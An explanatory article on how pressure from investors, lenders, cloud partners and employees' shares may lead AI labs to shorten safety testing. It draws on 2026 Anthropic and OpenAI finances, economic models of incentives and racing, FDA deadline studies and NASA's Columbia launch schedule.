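# How pressure from funders affects AI research and safety decisions

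## What is funding pressure, and who puts it on AI labs?

Funding pressure is any influence on a project's choices that comes from its need to obtain or keep money. For example, a lab (here, any company or institute that trains advanced AI models) has just finished a new model, and its testers ask for another month because they have seen behaviour they can't explain. The lab is also raising money from investors, who will settle their price in three weeks and would pay more if the model were already on sale. The investors haven't mentioned the tests and may not know about them, but the lab still has a reason to release early that it wouldn't have with several years' money in the bank.

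Whether to take the extra month is a safety decision, meaning a choice about whether and how to train, test, release, restrict, disclose or pause an AI system. If investors did press for a launch within three weeks, that would be investor impatience, meaning a funder's preference for visible results sooner than the work would otherwise produce them. The lab might also keep to its testing schedule but respond to the pressure by announcing an ability that its own results don't yet show. That would be a premature claim, meaning a public statement of a result that the evidence available at the time did not support. Funding pressure is the broadest of these ideas. It can exist even when every investor is patient, and it doesn't always push a lab to hurry, since a funder who fears a lawsuit or a scandal may want the month of testing more than the lab does.

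Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### Who supplies the money, and what they want for it

Venture capital funds buy shares in private companies and profit when they can sell those shares for more. Until then, they measure success by valuation, the price that each new funding round puts on the whole company. OpenAI took in about $11 billion in early November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price paid first, and Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz took part in the wider round. OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion,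 but lowered its target as investors grew doubtful about spending on AI infrastructure. These details all come from unnamed sources. Venture funds often ask for a board seat too, which gives them early information and a vote on the company's largest decisions, including whether to appoint or dismiss the chief executive.

A strategic investor wants technology, customers or cloud sales as well as a financial return. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Much of the money returns to these investors, because Anthropic has promised to spend far larger sums on their computing services. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, counts six roles for Amazon: investor, lender, cloud provider, marketplace operator,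 customer and competitor. Grandhi also notes that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any influence they have over the company is therefore mainly informal control, which comes from supplying money, computing power or talent.

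Strategic investors often use staged financing, paying in instalments that each depend on results or conditions. For example, Google and AMD tie part of their funding for Anthropic to its lease obligations or to the start-up of their equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). A lab that misses such a condition loses money it may already have planned to spend. By contrast, OpenAI's $11 billion was the first close of a round in which some investors pay a few weeks before others.

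Lenders want interest and repayment on fixed dates. Much of the lending to AI labs takes the form of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of these notes to the chip designer Broadcom to cover lease payments. According to UA.News, the notes carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest, and each dollar of debt would convert into roughly $1.18 of shares. These terms depend on revenue, not safety, but postponing a launch for testing can slow revenue and so make the penalties more likely.

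Convertible notes also inflate the reported losses. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which roughly $94.3 billion was a non-cash charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The charge arose mainly because Anthropic's rising valuation made the notes more valuable to their holders, so most of the loss does not reflect a need for cash.

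A company gains public shareholders through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, it must first file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business, finances and risks, and it can't sell any shares until the registration takes effect. It may submit confidential drafts beforehand. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published its S-1 on 26 October, but left the table of contractual obligations blank until an amendment on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Investors had that table for a little over two weeks before trading began on 19 November. Anthropic and some existing holders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and the first trade was at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after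 record IPO*.

An IPO lets earlier investors start to get their money out. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, described recent IPOs as "more and more about returning value to private market investors". The new shareholders can sell on any trading day, and they look for results every quarter. A bad quarter doesn't oblige the company to return their money, but it lowers the value of the shares the company uses to pay staff and raise more capital.

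Employees are also a source of funding pressure because many accept shares in place of part of their pay. Anthropic's staff, except the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most other holders must wait up to 180 days and the co-founders up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Staff who argue for delaying a model may therefore be arguing against their own financial interests. Some do so anyway, and one Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 and accused the company of acting irresponsibly (Financial Express, 2026).

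Governments provide money as investors and customers, and through research grants. A group of investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's November round, and the Saudi Arabian company Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI, Nairametrics reports. A state may care more about having data centres on its own soil or technology its military can use than about an early profit. Charities mostly give fixed-term grants. They don't expect a financial return, but a researcher who hopes for a renewal needs results to show before the term ends.

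OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how they differ from ordinary corporations. Musk bid so far above Twitter's estimated worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides price. This structure allows directors to put safety first but does little to compel them, and experts in the same article say Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Some investors could value the shares lower because of the structure, according to Axios' *Anthropic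 IPO storylines to watch*.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's figures are much better documented than OpenAI's, because Anthropic has published its S-1 and OpenAI's is still confidential. In the table below, Anthropic's commitments come from Observer's report on its 10 November amendment, and its cash figure comes from The Tech Portal. The total it raised before the IPO is the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The Rio Times reports in *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) that the figure for the March round came from OpenAI itself, but the newspaper found no company statement on the November round. Reports of the November round's size range from $11 billion, for the first close, to $15 billion, in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

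| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | $141bn before the IPO; about $105bn more in November 2026 from the IPO and a private placement | $122bn in March 2026; a reported $11bn to $15bn in November 2026 |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.8bn on 30 September 2026 | No public filing |
| Computing and infrastructure commitments | $900.9bn up to 2045, of which $70.7bn falls due in the year to 30 September 2027 | No public filing |

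OpenAI depends more on new money than Anthropic does. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation, according to Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Based on these figures, OpenAI will have to go back to investors much sooner than Anthropic unless its revenue catches up.

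### Why commitments press when no investor does

Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much it will sell. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft oblige it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, and it can cancel them only for a serious breach by the supplier. The payments are due on the same dates even if its next model isn't ready.

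Commitments of $70.7 billion over a year come to about $5.9 billion a month, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $5.7 billion a month. If the lab spent an extra month testing a new model, it would forgo only the additional revenue that model would have brought, because customers would go on using the older ones. That could still be a lot, because Grandhi reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. A manager who sees these figures will feel the cost of the delay without hearing from any shareholder.

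Anthropic's September cash and November proceeds together would cover the coming year's compute commitments more than three times over. But the company expects $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion in commitments to come due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). After the first year, the commitments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $68 billion a year. Unless revenue keeps growing fast, Anthropic will have to go back to its funders for more money.

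The word "fixed" is somewhat too strong. Infobae reports that when the total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. It also reports that, from March, Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX's AI unit on 90 days' notice. The total also excludes some items, including $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

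The pressure also depends on customer demand. In the third quarter, demand exceeded Anthropic's computing power, and the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). While demand exceeds capacity, delaying a new model leaves no machines idle, because customers using the older models keep them busy. The pressure should be worst when new hardware arrives before there are enough customers to use it. Anthropic warns investors that this may happen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

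Money a lab has already raised reduces the pressure from funders. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff in August that the $122 billion raised in March "gives us flexibility" about when to list, Financial Express reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day Anthropic listed that the new capital strengthened the company's resolve and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". His reasoning about the capital is sound but incomplete, and such a promise is easy to make on the day the money arrives. The share sale reduced Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers, but it also gave the company a large new body of shareholders.

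### Funders, rivals and founders

Suppose the lab in the opening example releases its model without the extra month. Pressure from investors may be the cause, as critics of the decision will probably say, but the lab may instead have feared that a competitor would launch first, or its founders may have wanted to be at the frontier. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would have persuaded the lab to wait. If a funder's demand was behind the release, guaranteed money would have been enough. A lab worried about competition would have needed its rivals to wait too. Founders driven by their own ambition might have released the model in either case.

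Competition clearly puts pressure on labs independently of their investors. Grandhi notes that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their usage as other models improve. That would be true even if a lab had no outside investors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the test of safety guardrails to come from competition. In Boston 25 News, she asks whether labs will "rethink some of those guardrails" as open Chinese models with fewer restrictions gain ground.

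Ambition is harder to document, but Anthropic's ownership is a reason to take it seriously. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they hurry, neither greed nor fear of shareholders explains it well. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to have AI systems improve their own successors, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That plan didn't come from lenders, although Anthropic needs their money to carry it out.

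Pressure from funders is hard to separate from competition and managers' own choices. OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed with its second-quarter losses partly because they had expected it to gain faster on Anthropic, according to Financial Express, so their demand was also about competition. Anthropic's managers chose to sign the commitments that now put pressure on them, while bidding for scarce computing power against richer companies. All three causes could explain a hurried release shortly before a funding round equally well. Attributing it to funders requires more specific evidence, such as a condition in a contract, a message from an investor, or a test schedule that changed after a meeting about money.

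## How can a funder's impatience change a safety decision?

An investor can rarely order a lab to release a model, but can make it harder to wait. Different kinds of pressure leave different evidence. A threat to withhold money may appear in a contract or a letter, and a board vote will appear in the minutes. A manager who acts on a guess about what investors want may leave no record.

Board seats, votes and vetoes give an investor formal control, a legal right to make or block a decision. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues that informal control can be just as powerful. Weiss studies companies that give formal control to "alignment stewards", people with no financial stake in the company. The best-known examples are OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's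 directors. Two companies are too few to generalise from, so Weiss asks whether a steward could in principle resist a funder who controls something the company needs.

### Withheld instalments

Venture funds also use staged financing, and a young company's bargaining position weakens as it spends each instalment. Suppose a lab has four months' cash left when its testers ask for a delay, and its main investor will pay for the next round only after the launch. The lab can look for another investor, but outsiders will wonder why the fund that knows the company best has declined to pay. Weiss points out that this doubt makes it much harder to raise money on reasonable terms. Weiss says a fund could use this advantage to demand the early release of an unsafe product, but doesn't claim that any particular fund has done so.

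Even a steward who cares only about the public good may give in. Weiss imagines a lab that could add a safety feature to its first product, raising the product's net value to society by 10 units. The lab's only investor threatens to withhold all further money unless the lab releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the lab closes, the product is worth nothing to anyone. The steward always picks the best option for society, with these results:

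| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Decision without the threat | Decision under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release; the lab closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

A funder's threat does the most damage when the product is already good enough to release, because the steward would then rather release a less safe product than none. A steward who refused every such compromise would be harder to threaten, but would also deny people products that do more good than harm. So a board can give way to an investor even if its members sincerely care about safety.

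The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat, that nobody else would fund the lab, and that the steward can work out what the product is worth. It also assumes that closing the lab does no harm. If the steward instead believes that closing the lab would harm society by 8 units, because a less careful rival would take its place, the steward would also release the product worth −5. A lab that thinks its rivals are more dangerous than itself is therefore easier to pressure.

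Funders of the largest labs may not need to make threats, because contracts such as Anthropic's notes to Broadcom already set the penalty for missing a revenue condition.

### Board seats and vetoes

Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to payment before ordinary shareholders if the company closes or is sold. They also tend to work closely with management, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. When the chief executive proposes delaying a launch, a fund's director on the board can ask how the delay would affect the next funding round. The fund can't force a launch alone, but the other directors have reason to listen because they know the company needs the money. If the chief executive insists, the board can appoint someone else, and a chief executive who expects this may never propose the delay.

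An investor who can veto a sale of new shares can use that power to press for a release, but not to order one. If the lab needs to sell shares, the investor can refuse consent until management agrees to a launch date.

Two features of venture investing make a fund's director more likely to favour speed. Funds spread their money over many companies in the hope that one or two will succeed hugely. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that this gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies. A fund with equal stakes in twenty companies loses a twentieth of its investment if one collapses, while the founders lose their company. Outside directors also know less about the technology than the founders do, even if they have technical training, because they haven't spent months or years on the particular problem. Weiss makes this point about both stewards and investors. A fund's director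 can easily check whether a launch happened on time, but can hardly judge whether another month of tests would find anything.

Investors have little of this formal power at Anthropic. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their structures mainly to resist ordinary shareholders, which left them exposed to "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who stand to make a great deal from the company's growth and who also provide something it can't do without. If they dislike a delay, they can bring the company to a halt, whereas an ordinary shareholder can complain or sell.

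### Dependence on a partner's computing power

Microsoft is the chapter's main example of a supplier with this power. Much of its investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of cloud computing credits, which OpenAI could spend only with Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to its servers.

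A cloud partner influences when new computing capacity arrives, what it costs and which customer gets the latest chips first, so a lab that is about to ask for more capacity has a reason to keep its partner happy. The partner may care little about the value of its shares in the lab. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to technology or new demand for the parent company's products. A cloud company that plans to sell the lab's new model loses sales for every week the model stays in testing.

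The partner may also be under pressure from its own shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was losing the AI race, and that Microsoft's shares fell on the news that OpenAI had dismissed Altman in 2023. Managers who have seen such losses may press the lab they depend on to move faster. But neither fall in share price shows that a partner demanded an earlier launch, and a partner that sells a model to its own customers will also suffer if the model causes harm.

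A lab that gets computing power from several suppliers, as Anthropic does, is less exposed to this pressure because no single supplier could stop all its work. But the lab would still struggle to replace a large supplier quickly while computing power is scarce.

### Employees' shares

Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In February 2024, for example, the venture firm Thrive Capital bought shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Because so much money can depend on one sale, employees have a strong interest in good news shortly before it.

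Suppose a lab announces a safety delay a month before its staff are due to sell shares. The buyers may lower their price or postpone the purchase, and some employees may then take offers from rivals. The lab can't easily replace them, so its managers have a reason to keep to the launch date even if every outside investor is patient. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says that the usual conflict between workers and shareholders is weak at AI labs. Employees elsewhere often fear that a company will raise profits by cutting jobs or wages, but skilled AI developers can easily find other work.

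This argument relies heavily on the reversal of Altman's dismissal, and the chapter concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. Staff who demanded his return may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have been loyal to him or afraid that the company would collapse. After an IPO, any one date matters less because staff can eventually sell on any trading day, but they can also see every day how the market values their employer.

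### Demands nobody has made

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They imagine a company with a responsible but costly policy, and a bidder that offers shareholders a high price because it plans to drop the policy. Each small shareholder knows their own decision won't settle the outcome, so they accept the offer even if they would rather the company kept the policy. If directors foresee this, they drop the policy themselves so that a bidder has nothing to gain. They may do the same even when they expect no bid, because many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift.

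A lab's managers can shorten safety tests before a funding round because they assume a delay would worry investors. The investors can truthfully say afterwards that they never asked for this. They might even have preferred longer tests, but nobody will find out if the managers are afraid to ask.

A funder's impatience can change a safety decision even when managers think the risk of losing funding is very small. In an invented example, another month of testing has a 5% chance of averting $2 billion of harm, so its expected benefit to society is $100 million. The lab would bear only 20% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, so its own expected benefit is $20 million. The delay costs $10 million in lost sales and wages. The managers also think there is a 1% risk that the delay will make an investor withhold a $5 billion instalment, which is an expected loss of $50 million. Society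 as a whole wouldn't lose the instalment, because the investor would still have the money.

| | Lab | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of the test | $20m | $100m |
| Cost of the delay | −$10m | −$10m |
| Expected loss of the instalment | −$50m | 0 |
| Balance | −$40m | $90m |

The lab skips the test, although society would want it done. If the instalment weren't at stake, testing would leave the lab $10 million better off. A risk of just over 0.2% of losing the instalment is enough to change the lab's decision.

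On the same figures, society gains from the test if the chance of averting the harm is above 0.5%. A lab with no instalment at stake would run it only if the chance were above 2.5%, because other people bear most of the harm. Having an instalment at stake raises that threshold to 15%. Funding pressure therefore explains why the lab skips tests with a chance between 2.5% and 15%, but the lab would skip those between 0.5% and 2.5% even if it had years of funding in reserve.

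The weakest assumption is that losing the instalment costs the lab the full $5 billion. Investors normally receive shares for their money, and the lab could offer those shares to somebody else. If it could replace the money on terms 10% worse, it would lose $500 million. A 1% risk of that is an average loss of $5 million, so the lab would run the test. At a 1% risk, it would skip the test only if replacing the money cost more than $1 billion. The example also assumes that managers know the probabilities and compare average losses. In practice they would have to guess the probabilities, and a lab that might go bankrupt without the money would probably give the instalment more weight than the average suggests.

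### Rewards for what funders can see

Funders can also reduce safety work by increasing the rewards for something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a person or firm, the "agent", who divides effort between several tasks for a "principal" who can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test can't measure.

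Suppose a lab's managers are the agent and its funder is the principal. The managers put effort a into visible results, such as launches and sales, and effort s into safety. The funder's rewards are worth α for each unit of visible results and β for each unit of safety. A simple cost of effort, chosen here for illustration, is

(a² + s² + 2γas)/2

where γ measures how far the tasks compete. If γ is zero, work on one doesn't affect the cost of the other. If γ is between zero and one, more work on launches makes each extra hour of safety work more costly, for example because both need the same engineers.

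The managers choose a and s to get the largest reward after subtracting this cost. They keep adding effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives two conditions: α = a + γs and β = s + γa. Solving them together gives

s = (β − γα)/(1 − γ²)

and, for visible results, a = (α − γβ)/(1 − γ²). Take γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. If α is also 0.4, the managers put about 0.27 units of effort into each task. If the funder raises α to 0.8, effort on visible results rises to 0.8 and safety effort falls to zero, although the reward for safety hasn't changed. The managers are working harder in total, and the funder never asked for less safety. To restore the original safety effort, the funder would have to raise β from 0.4 to 0.6.

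Rewarding safety more may be impractical, because a funder can count launches much more easily than accidents that didn't happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may then have no performance pay. In one of their cases, a homeowner wants a building contractor to work carefully and finish on time, but can measure only the timing. If the careful work is essential, a fixed fee is best, because any bonus for finishing early would draw effort away from that work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), one important task that is hard to measure can justify weak rewards for all the others. A funder that wants both speed and safety from a lab should therefore be wary of tying instalments to launch dates, even if it can't reward testing.

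Public investors can change these rewards without any of them making a demand. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growth and profit margins as a problem of this kind, and cite anecdotal evidence that investors shift their emphasis between the two. If stock market investors start to value growth more, α rises for every listed lab at once.

The result depends on whether the tasks compete. If γ is negative, each task makes the other easier, and a larger reward for visible results increases safety effort. This could be true of some tests that make a model both safer and more reliable for customers. It is less likely to be true of a search for rare dangerous behaviour that customers may never encounter. The model also assumes that managers choose their effort once, respond predictably to rewards and know what they are. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who enjoy some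 of their work and would do it without a bonus. A lab whose staff care about safety for its own sake starts with a higher β than its investors provide.

### Inflated results that fool nobody

Even intelligent investors may end up rewarding a lab for results it achieved by cutting corners. Stein (1989) shows why in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. In Stein's model, managers care to some extent about today's share price, and they can raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings next year, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Investors see the earnings but not the sacrifice, and they use current earnings to predict future ones.

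Investors know that managers have this temptation, so they assume that every company's earnings are somewhat inflated and mark them down. If they expect $5 million of inflation, they will read honest earnings of $100 million as $95 million. Honest reporting would therefore make a company look worse than it is, so managers inflate earnings as expected. Investors aren't fooled and the share price is right on average, but the company has still given up worthwhile spending.

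Let c′ be the amount a company gives up next year to gain the last extra dollar of earnings this year. In equilibrium,

c′ = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πw/r)

where r is the discount rate, π is the weight managers give to today's share price, and w is the amount by which investors raise their forecast of future annual earnings for each extra dollar of current earnings. With r at 10%, managers who don't care about today's price (π = 0) will give up no more than $1.10 next year for a dollar now, which is the efficient amount. If π and w are both 0.1, they will give up $1.34. If π rises to 0.2, they will give up $1.65.

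Stein notes that π is higher when a company has little spare cash and must sell new shares to pay for its plans. This fits a lab between funding rounds better than one that has just raised enough money for several years. Cutting testing also fits the assumption that outsiders can't see the sacrifice. Investors would notice if a lab cancelled a data centre, but they would struggle to find out that its testers had three weeks instead of seven.

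Stein acknowledges that the model may fit young companies less well. A start-up's profits may depend on a product it hasn't developed yet, so its current earnings are a poor guide to its future, and w is small. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic is near that point, having come close to breaking even on its operations in the third quarter of 2026. Investors in less mature labs may look at sales growth or scores on capability tests instead, and managers could inflate those in the same way.

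The economist Michael Jensen, by contrast, thought pressure from investors disciplined managers who would otherwise waste money on projects that suited themselves. Stein accepts that this can happen, but replies that investors who can't observe everything managers do are unlikely to cut only the wasteful spending. At a lab, the same pressure could end both a vanity project and a useful safety test.

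### Racing against other labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take, which slow it down. The team with the most capability after this deduction wins, and the fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster becomes. Every team would rather see a rival win safely than suffer a disaster, but each still cuts some precautions to improve its own chances. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that can see a close rival has more reason to skip precautions.

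This model has no funders. Funders could make the race worse by abandoning any lab that comes second, because labs would then have more to lose, much as they do when they are hostile to each other. Patient funders who promised to support the runner-up would have the opposite effect, but the teams would still want to win. The model also assumes that there is one prize, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that precautions always slow a team down. Today's labs release many AI models and share the market, so a lab that launches a month late loses only some customers.

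### When funders have less power

Sought-after founders can resist their funders and sometimes dictate terms to them. Venture funds often choose a young company for its founding team, so if an important founder leaves, they may be left with a company worth little. Weiss argues that a founder who threatens to leave over safety policy can endanger a company as much as a fund that withholds money. Anthropic's partners accepted mostly non-voting shares, which is consistent with founders having this leverage.

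This power doesn't necessarily protect safety, because a founder in a hurry can use it against a cautious board. It also depends on how many investors are still willing to invest, as OpenAI's reduced funding target in November 2026 shows. In a summary of the argument written for ECGI, a European corporate governance research institute, Weiss describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "celebrity startups" with a rare concentration of talent and star power. A less famous lab would find it harder to turn an investor away.

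Investors also lose money when a product fails. Weiss writes in the ECGI summary that profit-seeking owners support safety mainly because it can protect the value of their shares, for instance by preventing lawsuits, reputational damage or unfavourable regulation. An investor who expects to hold shares for ten years may therefore want the extra month of testing more than a manager anxious about the next quarter.

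Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, but the harm to other people may be much larger. Suppose a fund has a $1 billion stake in a lab, and an immediate launch has a 95% chance of raising the stake's value by 20% and a 5% chance of wiping it out. The stake would be worth $1.14 billion on average after the launch, so a fund with many such investments would favour going ahead. If failure also caused $10 billion of harm to other people, the expected harm would be $500 million, more than three times the fund's expected gain of $140 million. An investor who plans to sell soon has even less reason to worry, because the harm may come to light only after the sale.

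Some delays aren't worthwhile, and an impatient funder may be right to object to them. Weiss warns that stewards who know less about the technology than the founders may block a harmless product because they distrust the founders' motives. In the deadline example, a test with less than a 0.5% chance of averting the harm would cost society more than it was worth. A lab that shortened its tests after an investor complained may therefore have made a dangerous decision or a sensible one, depending on what the testers could reasonably have expected to find.

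## What do other fields show about deadlines and impatient money?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI lab was right to shorten its tests. Drug regulators' decisions are easier to judge because doctors, patients and manufacturers keep reporting harm for years after a drug reaches the market, so researchers can check whether hurried approvals turn out worse than unhurried ones. Records from the US space agency NASA and a survey of finance executives add evidence on how the expectations of funders and investors reach decision-makers.

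### Drug approvals before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs under deadlines that date from a 1992 law, which also has drug companies pay fees towards the reviews. The agency aims to decide on most applications within ten months and on priority ones within six. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals cluster just before these deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including severe warnings and withdrawals from the market.

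The finding is disputed. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported a similar pattern in 2008, but *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites two other papers that challenge the robustness of that result. The pattern is also hard to interpret, because a drug still under review as its deadline approaches may have worried the reviewers from the start. Such a drug could cause more harm than average even if nobody rushed.

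Cohen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by studying dates unrelated to when an application arrived. They collected 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the US and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month, and rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the US and the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Cohen and colleagues know of no regulator with a formal target for its output by the end of the year.

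Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs, after controlling for the disease and the year of approval. The result is statistically strong for the EU but weaker for the US, where it is not significant at the 5% level with the full set of controls. The excess was larger in years when December accounted for a larger share of approvals. In the US, a rise of nine percentage points in that share was associated with about 10% more reports for each December drug.

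The study also tested more innocent explanations. December's drugs were no more novel than others and hadn't spent unusually long under review, so regulators didn't seem to be saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. US drugs that should have come due in December, judging by their application dates, caused no more safety problems than others, which is evidence against companies timing their riskiest applications to reach a busy reviewer.

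Haste alone doesn't explain a surge in approvals, because reviewers could also finish reviews quickly by rejecting drugs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators lean towards approval because people can count approvals immediately, while harm may take years to appear. If regulators reject a drug, the company will object at once, and nobody sees the harm they prevented. This resembles the imbalance between visible results and safety in the two-task model, except that nobody pays the reviewers for each approval.

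Pressure from funders doesn't explain the timing well either. The FDA often cites its number of approvals when it asks Congress for money, but it counts them by fiscal year, which ends in September. If the agency were rushing to impress Congress, the surge should come in September. Safety reviews can apparently become less careful near a date even when no money depends on it, so a lab's hurried release in late December isn't, by itself, evidence of pressure from its investors.

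Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and EU. For the lower figure, they start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse reports for a typical drug. Adding 20% to the reports for those drugs gives about 18,500 extra reports. In the US, 7.6% of reports involve a death, so the extra reports would include roughly 1,400 deaths.

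This is a rough calculation. A report records only a suspicion that the drug did harm, and widely used drugs collect more reports, though the US results hold up after controlling for the size of a drug's market. The data also can't show how many patients benefited from a quicker approval. If regulators are normally too cautious, some haste might do more good than harm, but that would be a reason to relax standards all year, not only in December. One of the paper's proposed remedies is a second review in January for drugs that regulators approve just before the year ends.

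### A launch date at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. NASA was under heavy pressure from its funders at the time. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and the agency had to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress. Its plan for doing so centred on 19 February 2004, the launch date for the Node 2 module, which would complete the core of the station's American section. If NASA missed the date, it risked losing political support for expanding the station.

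The date was realistic when NASA chose it. Then other work slipped but the date didn't change, so the agency had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Managers made up time by cutting some tests, running tasks in parallel and planning extra shifts. They briefed the head of NASA every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the spare days left before the Node 2 launch. Managers also received a screen saver that counted down to the launch.

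In October 2002, a block of foam about a foot long came off another shuttle's tank and hit one of its booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended that the agency classify the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", as it had every earlier loss it knew of from that part of the tank. Engineers would then have had to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers rejected the recommendation and asked for a report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They later put the report off until after Columbia's flight. If they had held the November shuttle on the ground beyond early December, they would have missed the Node 2 date.

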